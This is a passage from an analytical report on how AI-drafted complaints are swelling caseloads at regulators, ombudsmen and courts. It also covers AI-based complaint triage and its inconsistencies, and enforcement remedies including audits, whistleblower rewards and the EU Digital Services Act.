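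In Bavaria, complaints and tip-offs about private organisations rose by 61% to 9,746, and the authority that handles them has 43 posts. PPC Land's *Bavaria's data watchdog hit a record 9,746 complaints in 2025* describes people sending in whole chatbot logs, letters with blanks left unfilled, and details the chatbot invented. The authority welcomes the easier access to its free service. But chatbots also refer people to the authority for disputes that belong in a civil court, such as a disagreement with an insurer about a disability assessment.

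Some of the extra complaints go to the wrong office. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees only the EU's own institutions, but in 2025 it received 2,725 complaints outside its remit, up from 555 in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) links the rise to automated and AI tools that misdirect people. Its staff still answered these complaints. Complaints within its remit rose from 108 to 133, but their share of the total fell from about one in six to fewer than one in 20.

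The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about the EU administration, reported that complaints rose 54%, from 2,264 to 3,490. The Ombudsman thought part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting the office to people who asked for help. Inquiries rose only 19%, from 415 to 492.

Courts have seen a similar change. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without a lawyer brought 11.33% of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. The share was almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year. Cohen-Sasson also checked complaints for signs of AI drafting in two kinds of case where the rise was steep. After correcting for false positives, he estimated that 13.9% of the complaints people had written freely, instead of on a court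 form, showed such signs.

Cohen-Sasson infers from the writing which complaints used AI. These complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and the plaintiffs won no more often. AI may have made some complaints worse, or it may have encouraged people to sue with weak cases that a lawyer would have turned away. Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the rise in lawsuits.

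Complaints may also be rising for reasons other than AI. Complaints to England's local government ombudsman rose by 33% to 27,625 in 2025-26, according to *What are people complaining about?* (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, 2026). In the same office's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributed the rise to a widening gap between what people expect of public services and what they get, and did not mention AI. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad rise. He thinks it would be surprising if AI had played no part, but calls the evidence circumstantial.

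The text of complaints provides more direct evidence. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from January 2022 to August 2024. By the end of that period, AI had apparently helped write about 18% of the text. That alone does not show that people complained more often, since some would have written their own complaints without AI.

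AI can help people whom complaint procedures have long shut out. The guidelines *AI in complaints* (Ombudsman Western Australia, 2026) note that it helps vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, also sees benefits for people with language difficulties. From a small sample, it estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. Some replies were clearer as a result, but others cited laws that don't exist. Professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any award, have also sent it submissions of about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

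The same ombudsman receives very few complaints about financial firms' own use of AI, although about three-quarters of British firms use it. This may be because it rarely harms customers, but a customer who doesn't know that software turned down her claim also can't ask a chatbot to write a complaint about it. AI has made complaining easier mainly for people who already know they have a grievance.

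### Software that sorts complaints

Complaint bodies can use AI as well. Britain's Property Ombudsman already uses it to manage the number and complexity of complaints, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won't have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*. The European Ombudsman lets staff use it to summarise documents and improve drafts, but not to decide whether a complaint is admissible or which complaints to handle first. AI could add capacity faster than hiring could, but complainants may find its mistakes hard to see.

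Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested three AI systems on real complaints about American financial firms. Priest had language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status, and instructed them to keep every fact. The systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Depending on the system, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Those rates are large given that one of the systems awarded money in only about 9% of cases.

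Differences between groups were much smaller. Writing styles that suggested older, better-educated or wealthier writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to style. An auditor who compared only group averages might therefore approve a system that treats individuals rather arbitrarily.

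Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewrites. One judged that 3.3% had changed a fact that mattered, and the other judged that 11.7% had. Decisions were still inconsistent among the versions that neither model flagged. Priest also tried converting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This removed most of the gaps linked to education and social status in one system, but it reversed two gaps in another and did not make individual decisions more consistent.

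Priest did not test human caseworkers, who may also be inconsistent. An authority might also use software only to choose which complaints to read first. An error at that stage can still matter more than a wrong decision, because the complainant may never learn why nobody answered. The Financial Ombudsman Service warns that rigid automatic sorting by financial firms could filter out vulnerable customers whose problems don't fit the usual pattern.

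### More complaints than an authority can handle

Suppose an authority can handle 1,000 cases a year and receives 5,000, so it can act on at most 20% of them. Suppose also that 1,000 of the cases concern serious harm and the other 4,000 concern minor harm. If the authority chose cases at random, it would take up about 200 of the serious ones.

Most authorities would prefer complaints that state the facts clearly and attach documents, since those take less work. Suppose an authority receives 4,000 minor complaints and 1,000 serious ones, and can take up 1,000 in total. Suppose also that 25% of the minor complaints are well prepared but only 10% of the serious ones, because people in serious trouble often have less time, less education or more to fear. The authority then has 1,000 well-prepared minor complaints and 100 well-prepared serious ones. If it picks its 1,000 cases at random from these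 1,100, it will take up about 91 serious ones, compared with about 200 if it picked at random from all 5,000. AI could narrow the gap in preparation by helping people with serious complaints to write them, or widen it if people with minor complaints use AI more.

Sorting complaints also takes time. Suppose the authority has 10,000 staff hours a year, a first reading takes half an hour, and a full case takes ten hours. Reading 5,000 complaints uses 2,500 hours and leaves enough time to decide 750 of them, or 15%. With 20,000 complaints, the staff would spend the whole year reading and decide none.

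Real authorities are not close to that point, but some are falling behind. The Legal Ombudsman for England and Wales received more than 14,000 new complaints in 2025-26, up 37%, and resolved 8,199, according to Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*. Alexander Roßnagel, the data protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse, said that with staff numbers largely constant, prioritising cases and longer waits would be hard to avoid, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*. An authority can save some time by treating similar complaints as one, as with Britain's super-complaints, but it can group only the complaints that people have sent.

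### Remedies, link by link

**Telling people that AI was used** helps them notice a possible harm and trace it. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps decide about them. In the invented chain, a notice that also said where to complain could in theory lead all 1,000 victims to consider filing. If 20% filed and the enforcer acted on half of those complaints, remedies would rise from ten to 100. Real notices will do less, because people skip them, and an applicant who knows that software scored her still doesn't know whether it did so fairly. Notices cost little to send. The main objection is that an employer who ignores the rest of the law can also ignore the duty to send them.

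**Trusted reporters** are organisations whose complaints an authority or company agrees to handle first. They help with the later steps because they already know the rule and have reason to keep their reports accurate. WhatsApp's lead to OpenAI about the scam network in Cambodia shows how useful an informed report can be. The reporters bear most of the cost, which a charity may struggle to afford. They also choose which harms to look for, so whoever appoints them influences which victims get help.

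Random audits find breaches that no victim has noticed. In one year, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission started only 54 of its 73,000 investigations on its own initiative, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement*, a summary of work by the legal scholar Daiquiri Steele. The federal workplace safety agency started about 44% of its investigations that way. Steele, who argues for many more audits, reports that firms the Commission audited were 70% more likely to comply later than firms it investigated after a complaint. Part of that difference may come from which firms were audited, since an agency that audits so few can choose them carefully.

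Audits of a random sample can also measure the complaint gap. If an authority inspects 400 randomly chosen employers and finds 80 in breach, it can estimate that 20% of all employers are in breach, give or take four percentage points. America's tax agency audits random returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. But random audits are poor at finding rare breaches. If one employer in 10,000 is committing a terrible breach, a sample of 400 has only a 4% chance of including it. Random audits also take up honest firms' time, and they fail if inspectors can't recognise a breach, as the Comptroller's second look at New York's bias audits showed.

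Steele expects that shifting to audits would cost no more overall, because agencies would spend less time on claims without merit. That saving depends on whether the law lets an agency set complaints aside. The Commission has a legal duty to investigate the charges people file, so it would need extra staff to do many more audits.

**Whistleblower rewards** repay insiders for some of the risk of speaking up. Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid between 10% and 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. These rewards total more than $2 billion. The money comes from offenders, but staff must check the tips, and rewards attract people who file in bulk. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

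Neither the EU's whistleblower tool nor California's SB 53 offers a reward. Copying the SEC's formula would add little to SB 53, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Even if an insider received 30% of that, the $300,000 might be less than a senior AI engineer would lose by leaving before her shares vest. Rewards work best when fines are large, so they would suit the EU's AI Act better, since its maximum fine rises with a company's sales.

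**Mandatory incident reports** move the work of noticing and tracing incidents to the company. European data protection law already requires organisations to report most leaks of personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 such reports in 2025, and half concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person. A low threshold brings in many small mistakes, which staff must read to find the serious ones. A high threshold lets companies decide that their own incidents don't count. Companies may also be slow to admit incidents, as OpenAI was about the German wiki.

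Automatic scanning can find breaches that leave a visible trace, such as a missing removal form or, with hash matching, a known image. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who work in or alongside European regulators about software that detects manipulative website designs. The software often searches for patterns that researchers have catalogued, while regulators need evidence of a breach of a particular legal provision. The interviewees added that regulators can pursue comparatively few cases, so a longer list of suspects doesn't by itself lead to more enforcement. They saw more use for tools that collect evidence in a traceable way. Scanning costs little per page once the software is built, but it can flag innocent people, and scanning private messages means reading what people write.

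### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act combines several of these remedies. It has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Anyone can send a host a notice about illegal content of any kind, including a scam advertisement, a deepfake or a pirated film. The host must decide promptly and tell the sender the outcome. A host that does nothing after a notice makes the illegality clear can lose its protection from liability. As in American copyright law, hosts have no general duty to monitor what users post.

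National regulators can appoint expert organisations that are independent of the platforms as trusted flaggers. Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' notices first, though they still decide whether to remove the content. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices each year, and a regulator can withdraw the status from one that sends many careless notices. The Act gives trusted flaggers no funding. Public bodies can also become trusted flaggers, and critics fear that governments will use the system to remove lawful speech.

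For harms that nobody reports, the Act relies on the largest services, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the risks they create, including risks to elections and public health, and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their compliance, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The European Commission can also open its own investigations and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual sales.

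The Commission said in 2025 that platforms took more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative, to enforce their own terms. Notices from ordinary users, trusted flaggers and public authorities together accounted for less than 1%. Most decisions come from automatic scanning, but much of what it catches is spam, and a single notice about a deepfake may matter more than thousands of deleted spam messages.

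Platforms also affect the number of notices through the design of their reporting forms, since users who give up partway through aren't counted. In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made illegal content hard to report, with unnecessary steps and confusing design.

People whose posts a platform has removed seem to benefit more from the Act. By the Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years, and platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, usually at little or no cost. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled only about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the platforms' overall error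 rate is probably much lower.

The Act also requires platforms to send the Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues examined 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. Even without these inconsistencies, the database would omit breaches that nobody had found.

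The Commission's own checks have found problems that notices would probably have missed. In July 2025 it announced preliminary findings against the shopping site Temu, whose risk assessment had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. A mystery-shopping exercise had shown that customers were very likely to come across baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules, and a parent can't usually tell by looking at a toy that it fails a safety test.

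But enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. It found that X had misled users with its paid blue check marks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The decision did not settle the part of the case about illegal content.

Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms. They could measure the complaint gap directly by drawing a random sample of posts, judging how many are illegal and comparing that with the number reported. The Act doesn't give them similar access to data from hiring software, because it covers services that carry other people's content.
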